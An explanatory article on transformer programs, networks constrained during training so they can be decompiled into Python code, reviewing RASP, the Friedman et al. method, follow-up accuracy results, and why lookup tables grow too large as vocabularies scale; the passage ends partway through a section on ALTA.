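# Why transformers that can be decompiled into programs have stayed small

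## How a transformer is trained to become a program

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction using numerical weights learned in training. People cannot easily tell from those weights what procedure the network follows. A transformer program is a transformer that its designers constrain during training so that a mechanical procedure can convert the finished network into discrete code, such as a Python script, that computes the same answers. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the method and used it to reverse and sort short strings, check brackets, classify sentences and label names in news text. Published examples have stayed small, largely because of the constraints. They use short sequences and vocabularies of about eight to sixteen symbols, or they handle language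 tasks in which a few dozen categories replace thousands of words.

The usual way to understand a neural network is to train it without constraints and then reverse-engineer it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This takes a lot of manual work and, according to Friedman and colleagues, still does not produce a complete and faithful description. They instead search only among networks that have such a description to begin with.

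### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which it treats as indivisible. Depending on the design, a token can be a letter, a digit, a word or a piece of a word. The vocabulary is the fixed list of possible tokens. For each position in the sequence, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers) that initially encodes the token and its position.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and returns a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query. Each layer also contains a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

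Both kinds of component add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. In an ordinary transformer, several heads may write to overlapping parts of this vector, so it is hard to trace which earlier results a later component uses. After the last layer, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest sum.

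### RASP, a language with the same parts

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's components. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2, ...), and computes new sequences of the same length. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every index, correspond to the feed-forward layers.

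Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, which is a condition on pairs of values, and returns a square table of true and false entries. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the predicate "key is less than query", query 1 selects only key 0, query 2 selects keys 0 and 1, and query 3 selects all three keys. `aggregate` then averages the selected entries of a sequence of values for each row of the table, so the values [10, 20, 30] become [10, 15, 20]. Together, the two operations act as an attention head that either selects a position or leaves it out, with nothing in between. A related operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected positions in each row. With the predicate "same token" and the input "hello", it returns [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

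A program that reverses a string needs three lines:

```
mirror = length - indices - 1
pick   = select(indices, mirror, ==)
answer = aggregate(pick, tokens)
```

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) traces where each line of a program ends up in a transformer. To reverse the string "abcde", the network first computes its length. The attention head in layer one averages a sequence that is 1 at index 0 and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.2 at every position. The feed-forward layer takes the reciprocal, 5, and subtracts the index and 1, which gives [4, 3, 2, 1, 0]. At each position, the attention head in layer two then fetches the token at that index, so the output is "edcba". Two layers with one head each are enough for a string of any length.

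RASP includes only operations that a transformer can perform. It has no loops whose number of rounds depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a predicate can depend on only one pair of positions at a time. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model or translation system in RASP, since they thought no programming language could express one. They had hand-written programs in mind, and a learned program can be much longer than anything a person would write, but their view is still relevant to how far decompilation can go.

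*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP code into transformer weights. The reverse is harder because, as Friedman and colleagues note, there is no clear way to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program. They therefore defined a restricted set of transformers for which the mapping exists and confined training to that set. Python is a natural language for the resulting programs because, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes, RASP can itself take the form of a restricted subset of Python.

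### The constraints

In a transformer program, the residual stream vector is divided into named variables, each with its own block of entries. A categorical variable of cardinality k takes one of k values and occupies k entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0 (a "one-hot" code). The input has two such variables, the token and the position. Each head or feed-forward layer appends its output as a new variable and leaves the existing ones unchanged. In a model that has only categorical attention heads, with L layers and H heads per layer, the vector therefore grows to (2 + L × H) × k entries.

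Reading is just as restricted. Each projection matrix in an attention head copies one variable and drops the others, while an ordinary projection matrix can blend all the entries of the vector. The matrix is a stack of m blocks, one for each available variable, and each block is the k × k identity matrix multiplied by 0 or 1. The m multipliers form a gate, a one-hot vector π whose single 1 selects the variable to copy. Every head has three gates, for its key, query and value, so after training one can state exactly which variable it uses for each. But a head cannot match on a combination of variables unless an earlier layer has merged them into one, whereas the symbolic transformer that Smolensky and colleagues designed by hand allows several variables in a single query.

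The predicate of a head is a k × k matrix of zeros and ones, with one row for each query value and one column for each key value. Each row has exactly one 1, which marks the only key value that matches that query value. Friedman and colleagues call this a one-to-one mapping, although several query values may match the same key value. The score S between positions i and j is 1 if the key value at j matches the query value at i, and 0 otherwise.

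Allowing only a single one per row rules out some convenient predicates. For example, the RASP solutions for sorting use "less than", which needs several ones per row, so no single head can express it. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several ones per row in preliminary experiments. They found that the models performed about as well but were harder to understand, so they kept the restriction, which limits the programs that training can find.

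Even with one matching value per query, several positions may hold that value, or none. RASP would average over the matches, but the output has to be a categorical variable, and the average of "a" and "c" is not a letter. Categorical attention therefore selects exactly one position, a rule that Friedman and colleagues took from Tracr. If nothing matches, the head selects the first position, which normally holds a start marker. It does this by adding 1 minus the highest score in the row to the first position's score, which changes that score only when the highest score is 0. If several positions match, the head selects the nearest one. In most of the experiments, the score is multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 at a distance of one position to 1/N at a distance of N, where N is the length of the sequence. A position's match with itself also gets the factor 1/N, so a head selects its own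 position only if no other position matches.

Counting uses another kind of head, the numerical attention head. It has gates and a predicate like those of a categorical head, but it adds up the values at all matching positions and returns 0 if there are none. The input contains one numerical variable, `ones`, which equals 1 at every position. With the predicate "same token" and the value `ones`, the head counts how often each token occurs, as `selector_width` does. This count is always an integer between 0 and N. If a head in a later layer sums these counts, the upper bound becomes N². Ordinary attention averages instead of summing, so a standard transformer would need an attention head followed by a feed-forward layer to do the same job. The values are bounded so that the program can be extracted, since a component whose inputs come from a finite list of integers can be written out case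 by case.

RASP allows any elementwise function, but each feed-forward layer in a transformer program reads only two variables, either both categorical or both numerical, and writes one categorical variable. During training, a small neural network with one hidden layer computes the function. Afterwards, a script runs the network on every possible pair of inputs and records the outputs, giving a table of k² entries when the inputs are categorical. In a program for checking two kinds of brackets, for example, one head copies the previous token, and a feed-forward layer reads the current token together with that copy. The layer returns 13 whenever an opening bracket stands directly before a closing bracket of the wrong kind, and a head in the next layer carries the 13 to later positions. The number has no inherent meaning, so a reader has to work out what it stands for from the table that produces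 it and the heads that use it.

For the tasks with small vocabularies, the token variable is a one-hot code of the token, while for natural language the model learns to describe each word with several categorical variables.

### Training and extraction

Gates and predicates are discrete choices, but gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small adjustments to continuous quantities. Friedman and colleagues therefore train a probability distribution over the options for each choice, using m adjustable numbers for a gate and k for each row of a predicate matrix. At every training step they sample a blend of the options from these distributions with a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which has a temperature setting that controls how mixed the blend is. They lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, which brings this soft model closer to making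 single choices but also causes problems. At the end they fix every gate and predicate row at its most probable option and switch to hard attention, which gives the hard model. A script then translates the hard model into Python. Each predicate becomes a function made of `if` statements, each feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table, and a library function applies the rules for ties and missing matches.

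### A worked example: a1b2b2a

The simplest published transformer program has two layers, with one categorical head in each and no feed-forward layers. Its input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter has occurred before, the answer is the number that followed it, and otherwise it is an "unknown" label. For example, the answer for "a1b2b2a" is 1.

Here k is 10. The token variable has ten values (four letters, four numbers, a start marker and a padding marker), and the position variable runs from 0 to 9. By the formula above, each position has a vector of (2 + 2 × 1) × 10 = 40 entries, and exactly four of them are 1. A mask restricts every head to earlier positions.

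Head 1 learned to use the position as both query and key, and the token as its value. The predicate that Friedman and colleagues extracted assigns position 1 to position 2, position 2 to position 3, and so on, and thus the head copies the previous token. Head 2 uses the current token as its query, the output of head 1 as its key and the token as its value. Its predicate pairs "a" with "a", "b" with "b", and likewise for "c" and "d". Run on the example, with the start marker at position 0, the two heads produce the following:

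| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of head 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Output of head 2 | start | start | start | start | start | 2 | start | 1 |

At position 7 the token is "a". The only earlier position at which head 1 wrote "a" is position 2, where the token is 1, so head 2 outputs 1. At position 5 the token is "b". Head 1 wrote "b" at position 4, where the token is 2, so head 2 outputs 2. At positions 1 and 3 the letters are new, so no key matches and head 2 defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can map to "unknown". Number tokens should match nothing, but every row of the predicate must contain a 1, so their rows all point to the padding marker, which does not occur in this input.

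In this task, ties do not affect the answer, because each letter in the training data is followed by the same number throughout a sequence. In "a1b2b2b", for example, positions 4 and 6 would both match the final "b", and both contain "2".

The extracted code lists a separate case for each position instead of using a general rule such as "position minus one". The case for position 9 is wrong, because it points to position 0 instead of position 8. This error is harmless, since the sequence ends at position 9 and no later position uses the copy. Training didn't correct it because training penalizes only mistakes that affect the answer.

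Friedman and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest test loss. The resulting program answered every example in a held-out test set correctly. They identify the arrangement of its attention heads as an induction head, a pattern of two heads working together that earlier work had found in ordinary transformers.

### The guarantee

The method's central promise is that the Python program and the hard model give the same output on every permitted input, a property called exact equivalence. This holds because each gate names one variable, each predicate has k rows, each lookup table covers all the inputs its feed-forward layer can receive, and the script that writes the code makes no approximations. The script also shortens the code without changing its output, since it only merges cases with the same outcome and deletes branches that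 no input can reach. Only the final classifier keeps real-valued weights, so the code contains a table of decimal numbers next to its discrete rules. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the whole as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous classifier.

The program is exactly equivalent only to the hard model, and the soft model that training optimised may behave differently. Equivalence also doesn't guarantee correct answers. If a network sorts a string incorrectly, the Python code extracted from it makes the same mistake, though a debugger can help find the fault. The equivalence covers only inputs made of known tokens and no longer than the maximum length. The hand-written RASP program for reversal works for any length, but an extracted program with eight position values has no rule for a ninth position.

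### The sizes of the original models

Besides the letter-number task and the language tasks, Friedman and colleagues trained models on seven problems that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Five had a maximum sequence length and a vocabulary size of 8. The two bracket tasks, which need only a few symbols, had a maximum length of 16. For every problem, k equaled the maximum length. The table gives the dimensions of the best model for each problem.

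| Task | Required output | k | Layers | Heads per layer | Feed-forward layers per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | "abbc" becomes "cbba" | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Histogram | how often each token occurs | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Double histogram | how many distinct tokens occur equally often | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Sort | "cbab" becomes "abbc" | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Most frequent | distinct tokens in order of frequency | 8 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
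| One bracket type | whether the string so far is balanced, can still be completed, or is invalid | 16 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Two bracket types | the same, with two kinds of brackets | 16 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These models came from a search over two or three layers, with four or eight heads and two or four feed-forward networks per layer, and five random starting points for each combination. The single-layer model for Histogram falls outside this range, and the paper gives no reason for it. Half of the heads were categorical and half numerical, and the feed-forward networks were split the same way. Each task had 16,000 training strings.

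Even these small models have a fair number of parts. The best one for reversal has three layers, each with eight heads and two feed-forward layers. Their 30 outputs, together with the token, the position and `ones`, make 33 named variables. Training took between five and fifteen minutes per model on an Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be why the sequences were kept to eight symbols.

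## Accuracy as inputs get longer and vocabularies larger

On the small tasks in the table above, Friedman and colleagues' transformer programs reached more than 99% token accuracy, the share of output positions that are right, on five of the seven. The exceptions were Double histogram, at 98.40%, and Most frequent, at 75.69%. Accuracy on several of the seven tasks drops sharply when the strings are twice as long and contain more kinds of symbol.

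### Doubling the length and the vocabulary

Friedman and colleagues first raised the maximum input length from 8 to 16, then also raised the vocabulary size from 8 to 16. They kept the rest of the procedure the same, including the training set size and the search over layers and heads. For each setting, they reported the test accuracy of the model that did best on a separate set of validation strings.

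The standard transformers trained for comparison had the same choice of layers and heads, and a vector of 256 entries at each position. They were tested after every pass through the training data, and the best version was kept. A transformer program has to be judged at the end of training, when its choices are fixed, so the comparison slightly favours the standard models.

Transformer programs and standard transformers both became less accurate on longer strings, and on most tasks larger vocabularies reduced their accuracy further. The transformer programs' accuracy fell much more, and in the hardest setting they were more than 50 percentage points behind. The two histogram tasks were the only ones where standard transformers had no advantage, possibly because transformer programs have built-in counting heads. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training procedure, since a person can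 write a transformer program that is always right for many of the tasks.

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed the training method and both kinds of attention head, and ran the same test on three tasks. Two student projects ran it on ordinary transformer programs. *Reproduction Blog* (Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues), a course project at TU Delft, reused the numbers of layers and heads from the best 2023 models instead of searching again for each setting. *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs* (Menon and Beloglazov), a student paper from Princeton, trained from a single random starting point. The table shows the results in percent.

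| Task | Study | Vocabulary 8, length 8 | Vocabulary 8, length 16 | Vocabulary 16, length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Lai-Dang and colleagues | 99.99 | 83.11 | 59.35 |
| Reverse | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.74 | 62.84 | 42.06 |
| Reverse | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.71 | 72.00 | 41.83 |
| Sort | Lai-Dang and colleagues | 99.86 | not given as a number | 87.6 |
| Sort | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.98 | 99.12 | 88.09 |
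| Sort | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.90 | 91.82 | 79.70 |
| Most frequent | Sochirca and colleagues | 82.07 | 74.75 | 53.76 |
| Most frequent | Menon and Beloglazov | 72.95 | 72.20 | 54.05 |
| Histogram | Sochirca and colleagues | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.93 |
| Histogram | Menon and Beloglazov | 99.95 | 99.92 | 99.94 |

The new method seems to help with Reverse, although some of the gain may come from the new search over layers and heads. On Sort, its 87.6% accuracy in the hardest setting is no better than the 88.09% that the TU Delft students got from an ordinary transformer program.

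How much accuracy each step loses depends on the task. Reverse loses a lot both times, Sort and Most frequent lose more when the vocabulary grows than when the strings get longer, and Histogram loses almost nothing. The loss from the larger vocabulary is a little surprising, because larger tables can't explain it. In this design k equals the maximum length, so it rises to 16 when the strings get longer and stays there when the vocabulary doubles, which leaves the predicates and lookup tables the same size in the last two columns. But more of each table matters with the larger vocabulary, because with only eight tokens and k at 16, half the rows of a predicate that reads tokens are never used.

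The number of possible strings also grows enormously. According to *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, preprint, October 2026), the maximum length of eight in the small Sort and Reverse tasks includes a start and an end marker, and only five of the eight symbols are ordinary ones. This leaves 19,530 possible strings, so a training set of 16,000 can cover most of them. By the same conventions, there are about 7.6 billion strings at length 16, and about four quadrillion if the vocabulary also grows to 16. Rules that fit only the particular strings in the training set are then no longer enough.

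This does not seem to be the whole problem, because more training data helped only in some cases. Sochirca and colleagues tried data sets of 5,000 to 100,000 strings. With a vocabulary of 8 and a length of 16, accuracy on Reverse rose from 41% to 78%. With a vocabulary of 16, it rose from 36% to 55% at 50,000 strings and then fell to 51%. Accuracy on Most frequent stayed close to 50% in that setting at every data size. They also saw the same decline on the training strings, so the programs had not fit even the data they were trained on.

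In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, another group of TU Delft students, trained models on strings of up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 symbols, with the same numbers of layers and heads as in the 2023 work. They too found that models trained on Reverse failed on their own training data as the length increased. They then tested each model on strings longer than any in its training set. On most tasks, models trained on a wider range of lengths did better on the longer strings, but test accuracy stayed well below training accuracy on every task except Histogram.

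### From 16 symbols to tens of thousands

Large language models use vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. These experiments doubled the vocabulary only once, to 16, and reaching 50,000 would take between eleven and twelve more doublings. No experiment increased the vocabulary without also increasing the length. Menon and Beloglazov mention a setting that does, but the sizes they list do not include it. The effect of vocabulary is therefore known only between two sizes and for strings of up to 16 symbols.

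Accuracy on Reverse fell by 21 to 30 points when the vocabulary doubled. Those losses must shrink at some point, because at that rate accuracy would reach zero within three more doublings, and even random guessing gets some symbols right. Two vocabulary sizes are too few to show when that would happen, or whether Sort would keep losing about 11 points with each doubling.

The standard transformers in the 2023 test also got worse, although much larger ones with much more training data handle vocabularies of tens of thousands. A decline at a fixed model size and amount of data is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. It is better evidence that the constraints reduce accuracy, because the transformer programs fell further than standard models with similar numbers of layers and heads, at a size where computing power was not a limit. The tasks also differ from language. Except in the bracket tasks,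 the strings are random, with every symbol equally likely, and a program for Reverse has to distinguish all the symbols. In text, many words behave alike, and a program may be able to group them.

In their main experiment, Menon and Beloglazov gave the model a count, at each position, of how often every token had occurred so far. In the hardest setting this raised accuracy on Double histogram from 50.89% to 98.14%, while Reverse, Sort and Most frequent gained only between one and about three points. But with a vocabulary of 8 and a length of 16, the same counts lowered Double histogram from 64.48% to 55.56%. Each setting was trained from only one starting point, so luck could account for a good part of both changes. The counts also make the input grow with the vocabulary, since each position needs one number per token, or 16 extra numbers for a vocabulary of 16 and 50,000 for a vocabulary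 of 50,000.

### Token accuracy and sequence accuracy

Token accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers. Sequence accuracy, the share of examples in which every position is right, does not. Suppose two programs reverse the same four strings:

| Input | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | dcba | dcbb | dcba |
| bdca | acdb | acda | acdb |
| ccab | bacc | bacb | bacc |
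| dabb | bbad | bbaa | adda |

Each program gets 12 of the 16 letters right, so both have a token accuracy of 75%. Program A makes one mistake in every string and has a sequence accuracy of 0%. Program B makes all its mistakes in the last string and has a sequence accuracy of 75%.

Lee and colleagues reported both measures for nine tasks: the seven from 2023 and two addition tasks that Oosterlaar and colleagues had introduced. In the version with hints, a letter in front of each digit marks its place in the number. They trained 2,160 models, using 48 combinations of layers, heads and feed-forward layers for each task and five random starting points for each combination. These are the scores of the best model they selected for each task:

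| Task | Token accuracy (%) | Sequence accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 99.96 | 99.79 | 0.17 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 0.96 |
| One bracket type | 99.89 | 98.60 | 1.29 |
| Two bracket types | 99.35 | 95.75 | 3.60 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 51.86 |
| Most frequent (frequency ranking) | 82.89 | 16.45 | 66.44 |
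| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 72.39 |

The best addition program gets three quarters of the positions right but fewer than 3% of the whole sums, although changes to the training data later improved this. On frequency ranking, accuracy is moderate when measured by token, but about five out of six rankings contain a mistake.

For frequency ranking and addition, the scoring inflates token accuracy. The answer is often shorter than the input, so a filler symbol takes up the remaining positions. Lee and colleagues kept the older scoring rule, which counts these positions. In "bbabcba", for example, "b" occurs four times, "a" twice and "c" once, so the correct answer is "bac" followed by four fillers. A program that returns "bbc" and four fillers gets the ranking wrong but scores six out of seven.

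Length also matters because each additional symbol is another chance for an error. If errors were independent, a program with a token accuracy of 99% would get about 92% of eight-symbol answers completely right, but only 85% of sixteen-symbol answers. This calculation is only a rough guide because real errors often cluster. For Double histogram, it predicts from the 98.41% accuracy that about 89% of seven-symbol answers would be completely right, but the measured figure is 97.45%. In the hardest setting for Reverse, if 59.35% is a token accuracy, as in the 2023 paper, and errors were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 14-letter strings would be completely right.

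Menon and Beloglazov's scores are probably token accuracies, although they describe them as sequence accuracies. They report 72.95% for Most frequent in the smallest setting, where the best of Lee and colleagues' models reached 16.45% by sequence and 82.89% by token. Menon and Beloglazov's figures for Reverse are also close to those of Sochirca and colleagues.

### Different results for the same baseline

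The published scores for ordinary transformer programs do not always agree, even at the smallest size. Double histogram is the clearest case:

| Study | Accuracy (%) | Choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 98.40 | best of 40 on validation strings |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | 66.78 | search over the same range, number of starting points not stated |
| Sochirca and colleagues | 64.11 | numbers of layers and heads taken from the 2023 paper |
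| Menon and Beloglazov | 99.88 | one starting point |
| Lee and colleagues | 98.41 | best of 240 |

Selecting the best of many runs probably explains much of this. Lee and colleagues found that sequence accuracy on this task ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across five starting points. A study that trains many models and reports the best one will usually report a score near the top of such a range, whereas a single run can score anywhere in it. Sochirca and colleagues trained five more models at this size, on data sets of different sizes, and all of them scored between 63% and 68%. The 66.78% in the 2025 comparison is also in that range. These results suggest that many runs settle on the same partly correct solution and that a few find a much better one.

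Differences in training may add to the disagreement. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training strings instead of 16,000. They also list a penalty on large weights and a cap on the size of the gradient, neither of which appears in the 2023 description. The smaller training set is probably not the cause, since the amount of data made little difference in the TU Delft runs. Menon and Beloglazov used a lower learning rate than the 2023 paper and stopped lowering the temperature at 0.1 instead of 0.01, which may be why a single run did so well. When Oosterlaar and colleagues trained models with the published settings, most of them scored higher than the paper had reported, and they could not say why.

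These gaps are large enough to change whether a new method looks like an improvement. Lai-Dang and colleagues report 91.81% on Double histogram, 25 points above their own baseline but almost seven points below the 2023 result. Lee and colleagues also built their own version of the 2025 method and tested it on frequency ranking from five starting points. Its token accuracy averaged 64.98%, against 81.78% for ordinary transformer programs, and its best run scored below their worst. Lai-Dang and colleagues had reported an advantage on this task, 80.80% against 76.44%. The rebuilt version did not reproduce it, though it may differ from the original in ways that affect accuracy.

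## How lookup tables grow with vocabulary size

The tables in these experiments could stay the same size when the vocabulary doubled to 16, but a further increase would make them grow. When a single categorical variable holds the token, k must be at least the vocabulary size. All categorical variables share the same k, so raising it to fit a larger vocabulary enlarges every predicate and lookup table, including those that never read the token.

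### The cost of each component

If queries and keys can each take k values, an attention head's predicate matrix has k² entries, and training adjusts one number for each. The extracted code is much shorter because it lists only the matching key value for each query value, which takes at most k cases. At k = 10,000, the trained matrix has 100 million entries, while the code has at most 10,000 cases.

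A feed-forward layer that is compact during training can become a very long lookup table when it is converted into a program. If the layer reads l variables, each of which can independently take k values, the table needs k^l rows. During training, the layer is a small neural network with l × k inputs, h hidden units and k outputs, so it has about (l + 1) × k × h weights. With two variables, 64 hidden units and k = 10,000, the network has about 1.92 million weights, while the table has 100 million rows.

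A third input multiplies the number of rows by 10,000, to one trillion. Each row stores one of 10,000 possible outputs, which fits in two bytes, so the table takes up 200 megabytes with two inputs and 2 terabytes with three. The script has to run the network once for every row. At a million rows per second, this takes less than two minutes for two inputs and eleven and a half days for three, and a program has many such layers.

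Two layers with two inputs each can sometimes replace one layer with three. To find the last digit of the sum of three digits, the first layer computes the last digit of the sum of the first two, and the second layer adds the third. This takes two tables of 100 rows instead of one table of 1,000. It works because the second layer needs only one digit from the first. In general, if each variable has k values, the first layer maps k² pairs of inputs to k values, so it has to discard information. If the answer depends on exactly which pair came in, a second layer that reads only this result and the third input cannot compute the answer.

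With three layers of eight categorical heads, the residual stream has (2 + L × H) × k = 26 × k entries at each position. Each feed-forward layer would add another k. Training needs all these entries because the soft model spreads its choices over them. In the hard model, each variable has a single 1, so the code can store it as one integer. At k = 10,000, each position takes 260,000 numbers during training and 26 integers in the finished program.

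The table shows how these requirements grow with vocabulary size. Its last row uses the vocabulary of Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight language model with 9 billion parameters. Qwen, the developer, gives the vocabulary size as 248,320, including some padding. Google's Gemma 4 31B has a vocabulary of similar size, about 262,000.

| k | Trained entries per predicate | Most cases in its code | Table rows, two inputs | Table rows, three inputs | Residual stream entries per position |
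|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 208 |
| 16 | 256 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 416 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 832 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 260,000 |
| 248,320 | 61.7 billion | 248,320 | 61.7 billion | 15.3 quadrillion | 6.5 million |

At the size in the last row, a single predicate matrix would have almost seven times as many entries as the whole Qwen model has parameters. The vector at each position would have 6.5 million entries, compared with 4,096 in the Qwen model.

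The extracted code also includes the final classifier's weights. There is one weight for each pair of vector entry and possible answer, so a program that predicts the next token would need 26 × k² weights. For the Qwen vocabulary, that is 1.6 trillion weights, compared with about one billion for a classifier that reads a vector of 4,096 entries.

### Why richer attention costs more

A predicate's code stays short because each query value must match exactly one key value. If a query value could match several key values, the trained matrix would stay the same size, but the code would have to list every match. The predicate "less than" has 28 matching pairs at k = 8 and about 50 million at k = 10,000. A person would write it as a single comparison, but a script that reads the matrix row by row lists every pair unless it can detect the pattern.

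Training now chooses each row from k options, one for each key value. Friedman and colleagues describe a version in which every entry is a separate yes-or-no choice, so each row has 2^k options. At k = 8, that is 256 options instead of 8.

RASP also has an extension, `select_best`, in which each query-key pair has a score and the head selects the highest-scoring match. With position as the score, it can find the most recent opening bracket at the same nesting depth. A head in a transformer program already picks the nearest match, which covers this case when a mask hides later positions, but this rule can't pick, say, the largest number. Friedman and colleagues consider scores fairly easy to add. But the code would then have to give an ordering of all the keys for every query value. With the keys "a", "b" and "c", the rule "a looks for b" might become "a looks for b, then c, then a". Eight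 keys have 40,320 possible orderings per query value.

| Type of predicate | What the code states for each query value | Items to list at k = 8 | Items to list at k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match | one key value | 8 | 10,000 |
| Several matches | a set of key values | up to 64 | up to 100 million |
| Scores | an ordering of all key values | 64 | 100 million |

Richer attention therefore loses the main advantage of the original design, in which a predicate's code grows only in proportion to k. It may still shorten the whole program, because one head with "less than" can replace several heads and a lookup table.

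### A hand-written program for frequency ranking

Some tables grow much faster than k². Lee and colleagues wrote programs by hand for seven tasks to find out what the architecture can express, and the frequency-ranking program needs the largest table. For this task, programs must list tokens with equal counts in the order they first appear.

The program has two layers. For each token in the vocabulary, one head counts its occurrences and another finds the position where it first occurs. A lookup table then reads all these counts and positions, along with the output position to fill, and returns the token that belongs there. Ties are part of the reason for the table, because a predicate can test whether two values are equal but, according to Lee and colleagues, cannot directly test whether one position comes before another. The table reads far more than the two variables a feed-forward layer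 reads in the trained models.

Lee and colleagues estimate that the table grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of ordinary tokens. In their small version of the task, N is 8 and V is 6. The start marker takes up one position, so each count can take eight values, from 0 to 7, and the six counts together have 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations. The estimate is rough because the table's inputs also include the first positions, and because many combinations can never occur.

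| Sequence length | 6 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 262,144 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16 | 16.8 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Vocabulary size matters more than length because it is the exponent in the formula for the table's size. With a vocabulary of six tokens, doubling the length makes the table 64 times larger. At length 8, increasing the vocabulary from 6 to 16 tokens makes the table about a billion times larger.

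With 16 tokens and a length of 16, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible input strings, so a plain list of every string and its answer would be shorter than a lookup table with 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. Most of those rows are useless because the 16 counts can't add up to more than 15. The answer depends only on the counts and the order in which the tokens first appear. A table of only the combinations of these that can occur would need 37,632 entries for each output position in the small version and about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ in the large one. Removing impossible rows would make the large table more than ten thousand times smaller, but still far too big to use.

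A program that compares two tokens at a time should need much less space than the one by Lee and colleagues, who do not claim that theirs is the smallest possible. At length 16, the count and first position of one token have at most 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, so a table for ranking two tokens needs 256² = 65,536 rows. Sixteen tokens form 120 pairs, which makes about 7.9 million rows in all. The program would be deeper, because further layers would have to turn the 120 results into a ranking. The figure of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ therefore applies to doing the whole ranking in one step, and is a poor guide to the minimum space the task requires.

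### Merging, default outputs and pruning

The number of branches the extraction script removes by merging query values depends on the predicate. In the program for two kinds of brackets, fifteen of the sixteen query values in one head map to the warning value 13, so the head needs only two branches. The head that copies the previous token in the same program still needs 15 branches for 16 positions, because almost every position maps to a different one. Merging only detects identical results, so it misses the regular pattern a person would see in this rule. A merged branch still lists all its query values, so merging can remove many lines of code while hardly changing the number of symbols.

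The script makes a lookup table's most common output the default, so the code lists only the other rows. In a program for Double histogram, one feed-forward layer learned to read the same count for both of its inputs. With counts from 0 to 8, only nine of the 81 possible input pairs can occur. The code returns 4 for counts of 0 and 1, and 0 for all other counts.

How many rows a default removes depends on the function. A table with k^l rows has only k possible outputs, so the most common one must cover at least k^(l − 1) rows. For two inputs and k = 10,000, making that output the default removes at least 10,000 of the 100 million rows, or 0.01%. If one output covers nearly all the rows, as when a layer detects a rare pattern, the default removes nearly all of them.

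These steps, together with pruning unreachable branches, removed between about half and nine tenths of the lines in the best 2023 programs. The program for one bracket type shrank the most, probably because its variables can take 16 values and the tokens use only a few of them. A program whose vocabulary fills all k values has fewer unreachable rows to delete.

These steps work on one component at a time, so they don't remove components that do the same job. *Weights to Code* (2026), which describes a similar design called the Discrete Transformer, reports that when a model has more heads than its task requires, several heads may learn to fetch the same earlier token. Each duplicate head makes the extracted program longer.

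Shortening the code does not reduce the computation needed for training or extraction either. The script can merge rows only after the full k² matrix exists, and it has to evaluate all k^l inputs of a feed-forward layer to find the most common output.

### Sparse rules and loops in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) avoids the full table from the start. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns hand-written programs into transformer weights, as Tracr does for RASP. Tracr writes a function of several variables as a table of all their combinations. ALTA instead uses transition rules, each of which sets a new value for one variable under conditions that include only the variables that matter. If no rule applies, a variable keeps its value.

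Suppose a program has to decide whether five letters form a word from a list of 10,000. A full table needs 26⁵ = 11.9 million rows, one for each combination of letters. A sparse version needs only 10,000 rules, one for each word, because all other combinations get the default answer.

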